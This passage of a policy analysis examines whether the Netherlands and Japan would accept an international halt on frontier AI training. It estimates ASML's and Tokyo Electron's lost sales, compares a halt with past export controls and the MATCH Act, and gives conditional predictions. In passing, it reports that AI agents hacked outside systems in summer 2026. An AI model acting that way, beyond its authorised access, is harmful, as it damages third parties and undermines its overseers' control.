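The Dutch and Japanese governments could not prevent most of the lost sales by refusing to join a halt, because many customers would no longer want the chipmaking machines. If American and Chinese companies stopped large training runs, a chipmaker such as TSMC might cancel a planned fab, and ASML would lose the order even if the Dutch had voted against the agreement. The export controls, by contrast, blocked sales to Chinese customers who wanted the machines.

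The two governments' consent would matter for enforcement, because they might have to track chipmaking machines, restrict them, or do both. Tracking EUV machines would probably take little work, because ASML sold only 17 of its main EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and its own engineers install them. Scher and colleagues suggest EUV machines as one of the first things to monitor. Tracking Tokyo Electron's machines would take more work, because the company sells many more kinds, some of which fabs also use for ordinary chips.

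Restricting sales to countries outside the agreement might also cost little if nearly every country had joined. But the restrictions would depend heavily on the Dutch and Japanese governments. A country that wanted to keep training could try to build its own fabs, but to make the most advanced chips it would need EUV machines from ASML and, most likely, coating and developing machines from Tokyo Electron. If either government refused to enforce the agreement, outsiders could buy equipment that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The hardest case would be an American withdrawal, because the Dutch and Japanese would then have to refuse machines to the ally that had asked them to restrict China.

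They could also lend or withhold diplomatic support. The Netherlands has a voice in the European Union, and Japan is a member of the G7. Their support would probably matter most before Washington and Beijing had agreed, when other countries could still help persuade them. It might matter less afterwards, because Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly every other state, first through persuasion and benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, then through sanctions if necessary. They would let the council admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which both countries have. A seat would give the Netherlands and Japan a veto, and is the obvious thing to ask for in return for enforcing the agreement.

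### Estimating the lost sales

A rough estimate of what an equipment maker would lose each year needs three numbers:

yearly loss = revenue × share that depends on AI chips × share of that demand a halt removes

The calculation below uses company sales forecasts. For ASML, it uses €44.5 billion, the midpoint of the company's 2026 forecast. Tokyo Electron expects sales of ¥3.7 trillion in the year to March 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Tokyo Electron H1 Profit Jumps; Announces FY Outlook* (2026).

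The other two numbers are assumptions, because news reports on the companies' latest results do not give the share of revenue that depends on AI chips. Recent growth gives a rough idea. ASML's sales were about €28.3 billion in 2024, so growth since then makes up 36 per cent of its 2026 forecast. IO+'s *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand* (2026) attributes the company's growth mainly to demand for AI chips. dpa-AFX's *Tokyo Electron Limited Reports Climb In Full Year Profit* (2026) puts Tokyo Electron's sales at ¥2.443 trillion in the year to March 2026, so one year's growth makes up 34 per cent of its forecast. The company has also linked its recent growth to AI.

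The AI share could be below 34 to 36 per cent because some of this growth had other causes, or above that range because some of the companies' earlier sales also depended on AI. The low case therefore uses 30 per cent and the high case 50 per cent.

The share of demand that a halt would remove is even less certain, because people would keep running existing models, which also takes chips. Companies might buy more chips as they found new uses for those models. They might also use more computing power for each answer, since they could no longer train better models. All this would limit the loss. But some customers are buying chips now because they expect much better models later, and they might cancel their orders if they no longer expected them.

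Equipment orders could also fall much further than chip sales. Suppose a fab can make 100,000 AI chips a month and its owner plans to buy machines to make 30,000 more. If a halt keeps demand at 100,000, the fab sells as many chips as before, but the owner has no reason to buy the new machines. The equipment maker then sells the fab only servicing and replacements. A production cap like the one in the MIRI draft could have the same effect.

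The low case therefore assumes that a halt removes 25 per cent of AI-related equipment demand, which might happen if the halt were short or the use of existing models kept growing quickly. The high case assumes 80 per cent, which is closer to what might happen if AI chip production stopped growing. The same percentages apply to both companies because there is no good basis for different ones.

| | Low case | High case |
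|---|---|---|
| Revenue that depends on AI chips (assumed) | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that demand removed (assumed) | 25% | 80% |
| Share of revenue lost | 7.5% | 40% |
| ASML's yearly loss | €3.3bn | €17.8bn |
| Tokyo Electron's yearly loss | ¥0.28tn | ¥1.48tn |

In the high case, ASML would have sales of about €26.7 billion, a little less than in 2024, and Tokyo Electron would have about ¥2.2 trillion, a little less than in the year to March 2026. This would roughly undo the AI boom, which is severe but not absurd. Losses could be even larger, since a halt could also bring down share prices and make chipmakers postpone investments that have little to do with AI.

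Profits would fall faster than sales. Tokyo Electron expects its operating income to rise by ¥0.54 trillion, to ¥1.169 trillion, while its sales rise by ¥1.26 trillion, so about 43% of the extra sales becomes operating income. If the same ratio held when sales fell, the company would lose about ¥0.12 trillion of operating income in the low case and about ¥0.64 trillion, more than half of the operating income it expects, in the high case.

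The national losses would be larger than these figures, especially for Japan, where more companies depend on AI. Advantest, which makes chip-testing machines, raised its profit forecast by 25 per cent in 2025 because of demand from AI data centres, according to Mint's *Japanese Chip Sector’s Earnings Show AI Appetite, Auto Slump*. ASML is also exposed through its stake in the French AI developer Mistral, whose training a halt would restrict. Tom's Hardware reports that a revaluation of this stake added about €510 million to ASML's profit in the third quarter of 2026.

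### A halt beside the export controls

For ASML, the estimates can be compared with the sales it probably lost to the controls in 2024 and with what the MATCH Act, as introduced, might cost it.

| Restriction | Yearly sales lost | Share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch and American controls, in 2024 | €1.0bn to €1.6bn | 4 to 6% |
| MATCH Act as introduced | €6.2bn to €6.8bn | 14 to 15% |
| Training halt, low case | €3.3bn | 7.5% |
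| Training halt, high case | €17.8bn | 40% |

In the low case, a halt would cost ASML two to three times as much as the controls did in 2024, but about half as much as the MATCH Act would. As a share of sales, that cost would not be much higher than the controls' was, because the company has grown so quickly since. In the high case, a halt would cost 11 to 18 times as much as the controls did and nearly three times as much as the MATCH Act would.

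A halt could plausibly cost more than the MATCH Act. If 40 per cent of ASML's sales depend on AI chips, a halt would only have to remove a little over a third of that demand to do so.

All these figures are gross, meaning they don't subtract sales that could go to other buyers instead. Subtracting those sales would make a halt look worse by comparison, because a halt would also reduce demand from the customers elsewhere who might take the machines that China cannot buy. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said customers were raising their forecasts "driven primarily by their views on the size and duration of AI-related investments", according to International Business Times Australia. Some were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. Those enquiries would offer ASML little protection in a halt, and they indicate how much business it could lose.

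No comparable estimate exists for what the 2023 controls cost Tokyo Electron, but losing every Chinese customer would cost it about ¥1.2 trillion a year if China still provided about a third of its sales, as in early 2025. That is less than a halt would cost it in the high case.

A halt that China joined might bring back some sales. Washington restricts chipmaking equipment partly because of what China could do with advanced AI, and under a halt inspectors could check Chinese data centres directly. The MIRI draft would also let members sell each other equipment for making advanced non-AI chips. But Washington could keep its existing controls for military reasons, and it could use its veto on the council to block equipment for Chinese AI chips. Any gain is too uncertain to subtract from the cost estimates.

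The length of a halt might matter more than any of these percentages. If customers believed that a six-month pause would end on schedule, they might only delay their orders. A halt lasting decades would repeat the loss every year and give ASML and Tokyo Electron less reason to develop new machines. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but in the main text they do not estimate the costs to equipment makers.

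### What the Dutch government has said

The Dutch government does not appear to have taken a public position on an international training halt. Its most direct statement concerns the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Renske Leijten, a Socialist member of parliament, asked whether the government agreed with that call. In the version the Tweede Kamer (2023) published, her question was about pausing the use of far-reaching AI, although the letter was about training.

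Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, replied that it was good that prominent people were drawing attention to concerns about AI. But she said the letter was largely about future developments, and a pause would not solve the problems AI was already causing, such as disinformation and its effects on education. Security.NL's *Van Huffelen* reports that she wanted to address known risks mainly through regulation, and pointed to the European AI Act, which was still under negotiation.

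She answered on 27 June 2023, partly on behalf of the economy minister, according to the official record (Leijten and Van Huffelen, *Vragen van het lid Leijten*, 2023). Three days later, the government published its order on chipmaking machines. It was therefore willing to restrict valuable exports on security grounds in the same week that it declined to endorse a pause. She argued that a pause would not help with present problems, but did not say that it would be harmful or too expensive. That leaves open what the government would say if it came to see future models as an immediate danger.

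By September 2026 the government was more concerned about safety. Prime Minister Rob Jetten wanted a Dutch AI safety institute, preferably set up with countries such as France, Germany and the United Kingdom. He also planned to discuss much tighter AI rules with like-minded countries at the UN General Assembly, according to ANP's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland*. The United States and China were not taking part, and rules agreed without them could not stop most frontier training. But the initiative shows that the Dutch are willing to gather diplomatic support for limits on AI.

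Laurens Dassen, leader of the opposition party Volt, goes further in his 2026 policy paper for parliament, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*. He asks the government to work towards an AI non-proliferation treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. He also wants it to encourage talks with companies such as ASML about building a verification mechanism into AI chips, so that inspectors could check how and where people use the chips. This would give the Dutch chip industry a part in enforcement, though the paper's list of proposals does not include a general halt to training.

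Dassen's own figures suggest that such ideas have had little support in parliament. He counted 40 motions that were mainly about the opportunities of AI and 29 that expressed some concern. Only eight were for regulation, and seven were for deregulation. He counted them in May 2026, before AI agents began hacking outside systems that summer, so members may now be more worried than his figures suggest.

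### Dutch and Japanese ambitions for AI

In June 2026 Willemijn Aerdts, the Dutch state secretary for the digital economy, called it essential for the Netherlands to build more AI capacity of its own, according to Security.NL's *Staatssecretaris*. She added that depending on American companies did not prevent the Netherlands or the EU from regulating AI. In an international strategy sent to parliament in July, the Dutch government (2026) promised to strengthen European AI infrastructure and build coalitions against misuse.

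In November the cabinet adopted a broader plan. The official announcement, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026), says the cabinet wants to make it easier for Dutch AI companies to grow and to keep the country's access to the best AI technology. The cabinet also wants to set limits, since not everything technically possible is good for society. The announcement does not mention a pause or a halt. According to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026), the plan sets aside €120 million for a European AI project and describes ASML as a "unique asset in the global AI stack".

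The budget for these ambitions is modest. The government refused to provide the 17 per cent guarantee needed for a Dutch bid for one of seven European AI "gigafactories", data centres with at least 75,000 to 100,000 AI chips each. IO+'s *Netherlands says no to AI gigafactory, and that's a problem* (2026) reports that the country will instead get a much smaller €200 million facility in Groningen. The Netherlands therefore has little frontier training to give up, and most of its direct losses from a halt would come through ASML and its suppliers.

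A halt could still conflict with the Dutch aim of depending less on American companies. Under the MIRI draft, those companies could keep running the large models they have already trained, while a European competitor could not train a new model of the same size. The Netherlands would keep access to today's best AI but might have to keep buying it from the same few suppliers. A higher limit on training would reduce this problem but would also allow more of the training the agreement is meant to stop.

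Japan has spent much more on its ambitions. It has allocated about ¥5.7 trillion since 2021 to revive its chip industry, and Mint reports that lawmakers want to secure around ¥1 trillion a year for chips and AI. In May 2025 parliament passed a law that promotes AI research and use and contains no penalties for developers. Japan has also worked on safety, leading the Hiroshima AI Process as chair of the G7 in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code that asks developers to test advanced models and reduce their risks. Because the code is meant for developers who continue training, it is little evidence of whether Japan would agree to a halt.

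Rapidus gives the Japanese government another reason to be cautious about a halt. The company plans to begin mass production of 2-nanometre chips in 2027, and AI developers are among the most likely buyers. A halt that started soon could take away many of its potential customers before it had established itself.

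## What the precedent predicts about a halt

The export controls are the closest precedent for a training halt, although none of them needed China's consent. The table compares a halt with the three main American requests. It measures cost by ASML's sales, because no Japanese company has published comparable figures. The 2019 request went only to the Netherlands.

| | EUV sale, 2019 | Controls of 2023 | MATCH Act as introduced | Global halt |
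|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to ASML | One order of about $150m, then any later EUV sales to China | €1.0bn to €1.6bn in 2024, including the effect of US rules | €6.2bn to €6.8bn a year | €3.3bn to €17.8bn a year |
| Source of pressure | US lobbying and a reported threat over components | US lobbying and a reported threat to apply US law | A deadline, then US law | Unknown, perhaps the US and China together |
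| Compensation | None known | No known payment, but the US restricted its own firms first | None in the text | Access to AI infrastructure, in one draft |
| Carve-outs | All older machines | Two older immersion models and most servicing | Foreign-owned fabs already in China | Existing models, smaller training runs, chips for other uses |
| Duration | Open-ended | Open-ended | Open-ended | Six months to decades |
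| Does a rival gain? | Not soon, because nobody else sold EUV machines | Chinese toolmakers, slowly | Chinese toolmakers, probably faster | Any country that keeps training |
| Answer | The licence lapsed | Narrower rules than Washington wanted | Dutch opposition, no public Japanese answer | Nobody has asked |

The 2019 request cost more than it first appeared to, because the Dutch gave up only one order at the time but ASML still cannot sell EUV machines to China. Governments may find it easier to accept a loss that builds up over time than one that somebody has calculated in advance, as ASML's finance chief did for the MATCH Act. A halt might therefore meet less resistance if it began as a six-month pause that governments could extend, though the Dutch and Japanese governments would have good reason to distrust such a pause.

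### A restriction on everyone

The United States designed the export controls to hold back China, so a Dutch or Japanese minister could defend them by pointing to Chinese weapons, whether or not that was the main reason for agreeing. A halt would reduce the danger from AI itself without giving either country an advantage over a rival. A government that doubts this danger would get little in return for the lost sales. Shared concern about China is therefore the least useful of the three explanations for predicting the response to a halt. The other two, American pressure and a low financial cost, could still matter.

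A rule that binds everyone is easier to defend as fair. In 2026, Dutch ministers complained that Washington was asking more of its allies than of Nvidia. They would struggle to make that complaint about an agreement that stopped American AI developers first.

The two governments would also gain less by refusing. In 2023 the Netherlands could have kept ASML's Chinese sales by saying no, at least until Washington applied its own law. Once American and Chinese companies had stopped training, a refusal would save only the sales to countries outside the agreement. Suppose those countries accounted for 5 per cent of AI-related demand, an invented figure, and half of ASML's €44.5 billion in sales depended on AI:

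5% × 50% × €44.5bn ≈ €1.1bn

The halt might then cost ASML €17.8 billion a year, but only about €1.1 billion of that would result from Dutch consent. The €1.1 billion is close to what the controls cost the company in 2024. So if the United States and China had already agreed to a halt, the Dutch government would face a decision much like the one it made in 2023.

Before such an agreement, Dutch lobbying might help prevent a halt altogether, and the government could hope to save the whole €17.8 billion. It could therefore answer the same proposal differently before an agreement than after one.

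### China's part

China protested the controls and warned Japan that it would retaliate over further ones. If China joined a halt, it would have no reason to punish the Netherlands or Japan for joining too. This would matter most to Japan, where Toyota's fear of losing Chinese minerals complicated the American request of 2024.

But both governments would have to rely on China to keep its promises, which none of the American requests since 2018 required. This would be especially hard for Japan, because it accepted the 2023 controls partly out of concern about Chinese military power. Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, Japan would depend on inspections of Chinese data centres, and Beijing could veto sales by Japanese equipment companies. Japan's acceptance of the American controls is therefore weak evidence that it would accept an arrangement run jointly by Washington and Beijing.

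### Would Washington go first again?

In a halt, Washington could again accept losses first, as it did in 2022, by stopping American developers before asking anything of the Dutch or Japanese. The losses would be far larger than in 2022, which would make the move more convincing but also less likely.

In 2025 President Trump agreed to suspend for one year a new rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. Amuse on X presents this as an example of what the United States can gain by being willing to negotiate its export rules. An ally might worry instead, with some reason, that Washington would give up its own side of a halt in a negotiation after the ally's companies had already lost their orders.

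### The optimistic inference

Optimists can argue that both governments accept commercial losses when three conditions hold: the United States leads, rivals cannot take over the lost business, and security is at stake. These conditions roughly held in 2023. They could also hold for a halt if American developers stopped first and both governments came to see advanced AI as a serious danger. No company other than ASML could sell EUV machines to a country that kept training.

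The sanctions on Russia support this argument, because the two governments accepted much larger and more visible costs once they saw an immediate threat. Under American economic pressure, Japan also pledged $550 billion of investment and loans to the United States in 2025 in exchange for lower tariffs, according to Jiji Press' *U.S. Chip Project Significant for Japan-U.S. AI Edge*. That is about ¥88 trillion at 2026 exchange rates, or roughly a seventh of Japan's yearly national output. By comparison, Tokyo Electron's estimated lost sales in the high case for a halt are about ¥1.5 trillion a year.

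The comparison overstates the case for optimism, though. Japan got tariff cuts in return for the pledge and expects to receive assets or repayments for much of the money, whereas an equipment maker would not recover its lost sales. Some of the money is also going into chip factories. In October 2026 Ryosei Akazawa, the METI minister, praised one such project, two GlobalFoundries plants in New York, as a way for the two countries to "secure a competitive advantage in the age of artificial intelligence". The pledge shows that Japan will agree to a great deal under pressure, but it also gives Japan another reason to want AI to keep growing.

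The best reply to the optimists is that complying with the 2023 request also required little sacrifice, which may be why the other conditions were enough. The Russian case is not open to this objection, but the threat there was an invasion that everyone could see. After AI agents hacked outside systems in the summer of 2026, the Dutch prime minister called for tighter rules but not for a halt. The optimists' prediction therefore seems to depend on a much more alarming event, or much stronger evidence of danger, than either government has seen so far.

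### The pessimistic inference

Pessimists can point out that the Dutch accepted a request that required little sacrifice and resisted one that required more. A halt could require a greater sacrifice than the MATCH Act, so the Dutch would probably resist it even harder. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act as Dutch Parliament rallies* (2026) describes the government's warning in late November as one of its strongest yet to Washington over ASML.

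However, the MATCH Act is also more coercive than the earlier requests. It leaves allies little to negotiate, whereas under existing law, as Amuse on X points out, the president need only seek consistent controls from them "to the extent possible". Dutch ministers object to losing national control as well as sales, and nobody has yet made an expensive request of them without coercion. They might find a negotiated halt easier to accept than an American bill that cost them less.

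Opposing a bill is also different from refusing to comply with a law. Dutch ministers objected to the American measures in 2022 and announced their own controls four months later. The only clear test of how the Dutch respond once American law is in force involved the two older ASML machines, and the Dutch adopted a matching control.

The pessimists have the better argument that the Dutch would not volunteer for an expensive halt. They have less convincing evidence that the Dutch would keep refusing once the United States, alone or with China, had decided on one. There is little evidence about Japan, because its government has not publicly answered the more expensive request.

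### How much a cheap request tells us

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the 2023 agreement is such weak evidence. Suppose a government is either willing or unwilling to bear large costs for security. Before seeing what it does, an observer puts the probability that it is willing at 30 per cent. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the starting odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, then gives:

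new odds = old odds × (chance of this response if willing ÷ chance of this response if unwilling)

Nearly any government might agree to an easy request from its main ally. Suppose a willing government would do so 95 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 85 per cent. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, and the new odds are about 0.48. This gives a probability of 0.48 ÷ 1.48, or 32 per cent, so the observer has learned almost nothing from the agreement.

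The next table starts from that 32 per cent and shows four possible responses to an expensive request. Each row is a separate case.

| Response to an expensive request | Chance if willing | Chance if unwilling | Ratio | New probability of being willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts, though it could safely refuse | 70% | 10% | 7.0 | 77% |
| Refuses, though it could safely accept | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 14% |
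| Lobbies against it before it becomes law | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 26% |
| Complies because US law would impose the loss anyway | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 38% |

If the government is free to choose, its answer to the expensive request moves the probability by 45 percentage points in one direction or 18 in the other. The cheap request moved it by two. The MATCH Act falls between these cases. The Dutch campaign against the bill should lower the observer's estimate only a little, because even a willing government might dislike being coerced. If the bill passes and the Dutch then adopt matching rules, the estimate should not rise much either, because ASML could lose the same sales under American law even without those rules.

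More small concessions would add little evidence. The Dutch have made about four: the lapsed EUV licence, the 2023 order, the licence requirement for two older models, and the controls on inspection tools. Counting each as an independent test with the same ratio raises the original 30 per cent to only 40 per cent. Even that is too high, because one concession made the next more likely.

The result depends most on how costly the 2023 request looked at the time. Ministers expected limited effects, so a ratio close to 1.12 seems more reasonable than 1.9. The higher ratio would apply if they had taken the worst-case estimate from the bank ING seriously, because an unwilling government might then have accepted only half the time. With that ratio, the first step would raise the probability from 30 to 45 per cent.

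### Weaknesses in the evidence

In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments each had a reason to agree to the controls if the other did, so their decisions are not two independent cases. A third government, approached separately, might have refused.

Washington also chose its requests, and officials had little reason to spend months pressing for something they knew an ally would reject. Allies therefore probably accepted the known requests more often than they would have accepted a random selection. CSIS called EUV the easiest area of the 2023 agreement, since the Dutch had already stopped those exports. Members of Congress chose the terms of the MATCH Act with less concern for whether allies would agree, so it is a somewhat better guide to how far the Dutch and Japanese governments can be pushed, but neither has yet had to give a final answer.

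The Dutch and Japanese governments' net loss depends partly on the unpublished terms of their January 2023 agreement with Washington. The loss was even smaller than it appears if Washington promised them something valuable, and larger if they promised to refuse most licence applications for exports to China. ASML's large sales to China since then are evidence against such a broad promise by the Dutch, at least for older machines.

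Japan's situation has also changed. In July 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government relaxed its usual fiscal limits to support ¥370 trillion of public and private investment by fiscal 2040 (Li 2026, *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*). Of that, ¥101.6 trillion is for AI and chips (Yu 2026, *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*). Fumio Kishida's government had much less at stake in AI when it agreed to the controls in 2023.

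*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 13 actors affected by the American chip rules of 2022. The model representing ASML and the Japanese and Korean toolmakers favored looser controls, and the actors almost never changed their positions. The simulation deserves little weight here because it did not include a halt, the models had probably learned about the real events in training, and their assigned interests largely determined their answers.

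### Conditional predictions

"Accepting" a halt here means adopting the export restrictions and monitoring that the agreement requires. The percentages are rough judgements because there is too little evidence to calculate them.

If the United States and China had already signed a halt and begun to enforce it at home, the Netherlands would probably accept it (about 85 per cent likely), since refusing would recover few sales and risk trouble with both powers. Japan would probably accept too (perhaps 75 per cent), but more slowly, because it distrusts China. Both governments would bargain over the terms. Judging by the 2023 rules, they would want a narrow list of machines, national officials deciding on each sale, and permission to keep servicing existing equipment. They would resist a Chinese veto over sales to friendly countries much more strongly than a ban on sales to countries outside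 the agreement. A seat on the council that ran the agreement might be enough to satisfy them.

These estimates would fall if the halt had no end date and capped chip production from the start. They would also fall if Washington and Beijing asked for support before firmly committing themselves, because the Dutch and Japanese governments might still hope to prevent the halt.

A halt imposed by Washington alone would go much less smoothly. China would still be training, so the Dutch and Japanese would have to cut off more Chinese customers and risk retaliation. The Dutch would almost certainly object in public and seek European support, as they have over the MATCH Act. Japan would probably negotiate in private. Without a credible American threat, the chance that either government would accept the full restrictions within a year is perhaps 15 per cent.

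With such a threat, the Netherlands would have perhaps a 60 per cent chance of adopting most of the equipment controls within two years. ASML would still need light sources from California, and the Dutch government would rather issue its own licences than leave the decisions to American officials. Japan's chance might be similar, although its companies rely more on their own technology, which would give Washington less leverage. Both estimates assume that Washington had stopped American developers first. If it exempted them, the two governments could say that the policy protected American companies and would have a much stronger case for delay.

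Compensation would improve the chances in either situation, but it would have to be far larger than any known from the earlier negotiations. At ASML's 2024 gross margin, a halt would reduce the company's gross profit by about €1.7 billion a year in the low case and €9.1 billion in the high case. The whole Project Beethoven chip programme was worth €2.5 billion. Partial compensation might be enough if the halt were short and customers delayed orders rather than cancelling them. If the halt lasted decades, governments would also have to replace some of the research funding that now comes from the companies' sales.

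Access to advanced AI chips, the main incentive in Belfield's proposal, could help Dutch and Japanese companies that want to use AI, but it would do little for ASML or Tokyo Electron, which need customers to order machines. Compensation would not address the Dutch objection to foreign control, so the Netherlands would be most likely to accept a halt if it also got a vote on the rules. It might then support one even before Washington and Beijing had agreed. The chance of such early support is perhaps 10 per cent with neither compensation nor a vote, and might be closer to 35 per cent with both.

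Japan would probably ask for help with Rapidus first. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus*, the government put ¥250 billion into the company between February and June 2026 and would get up to 60 per cent of the voting rights if Rapidus ran into financial difficulty. A halt could cause such difficulty and leave the state in charge of a factory with too few customers. Guaranteed orders for chips that the agreement still allowed might persuade Japan more than a cash payment to Tokyo Electron, which could survive a bad year without help.
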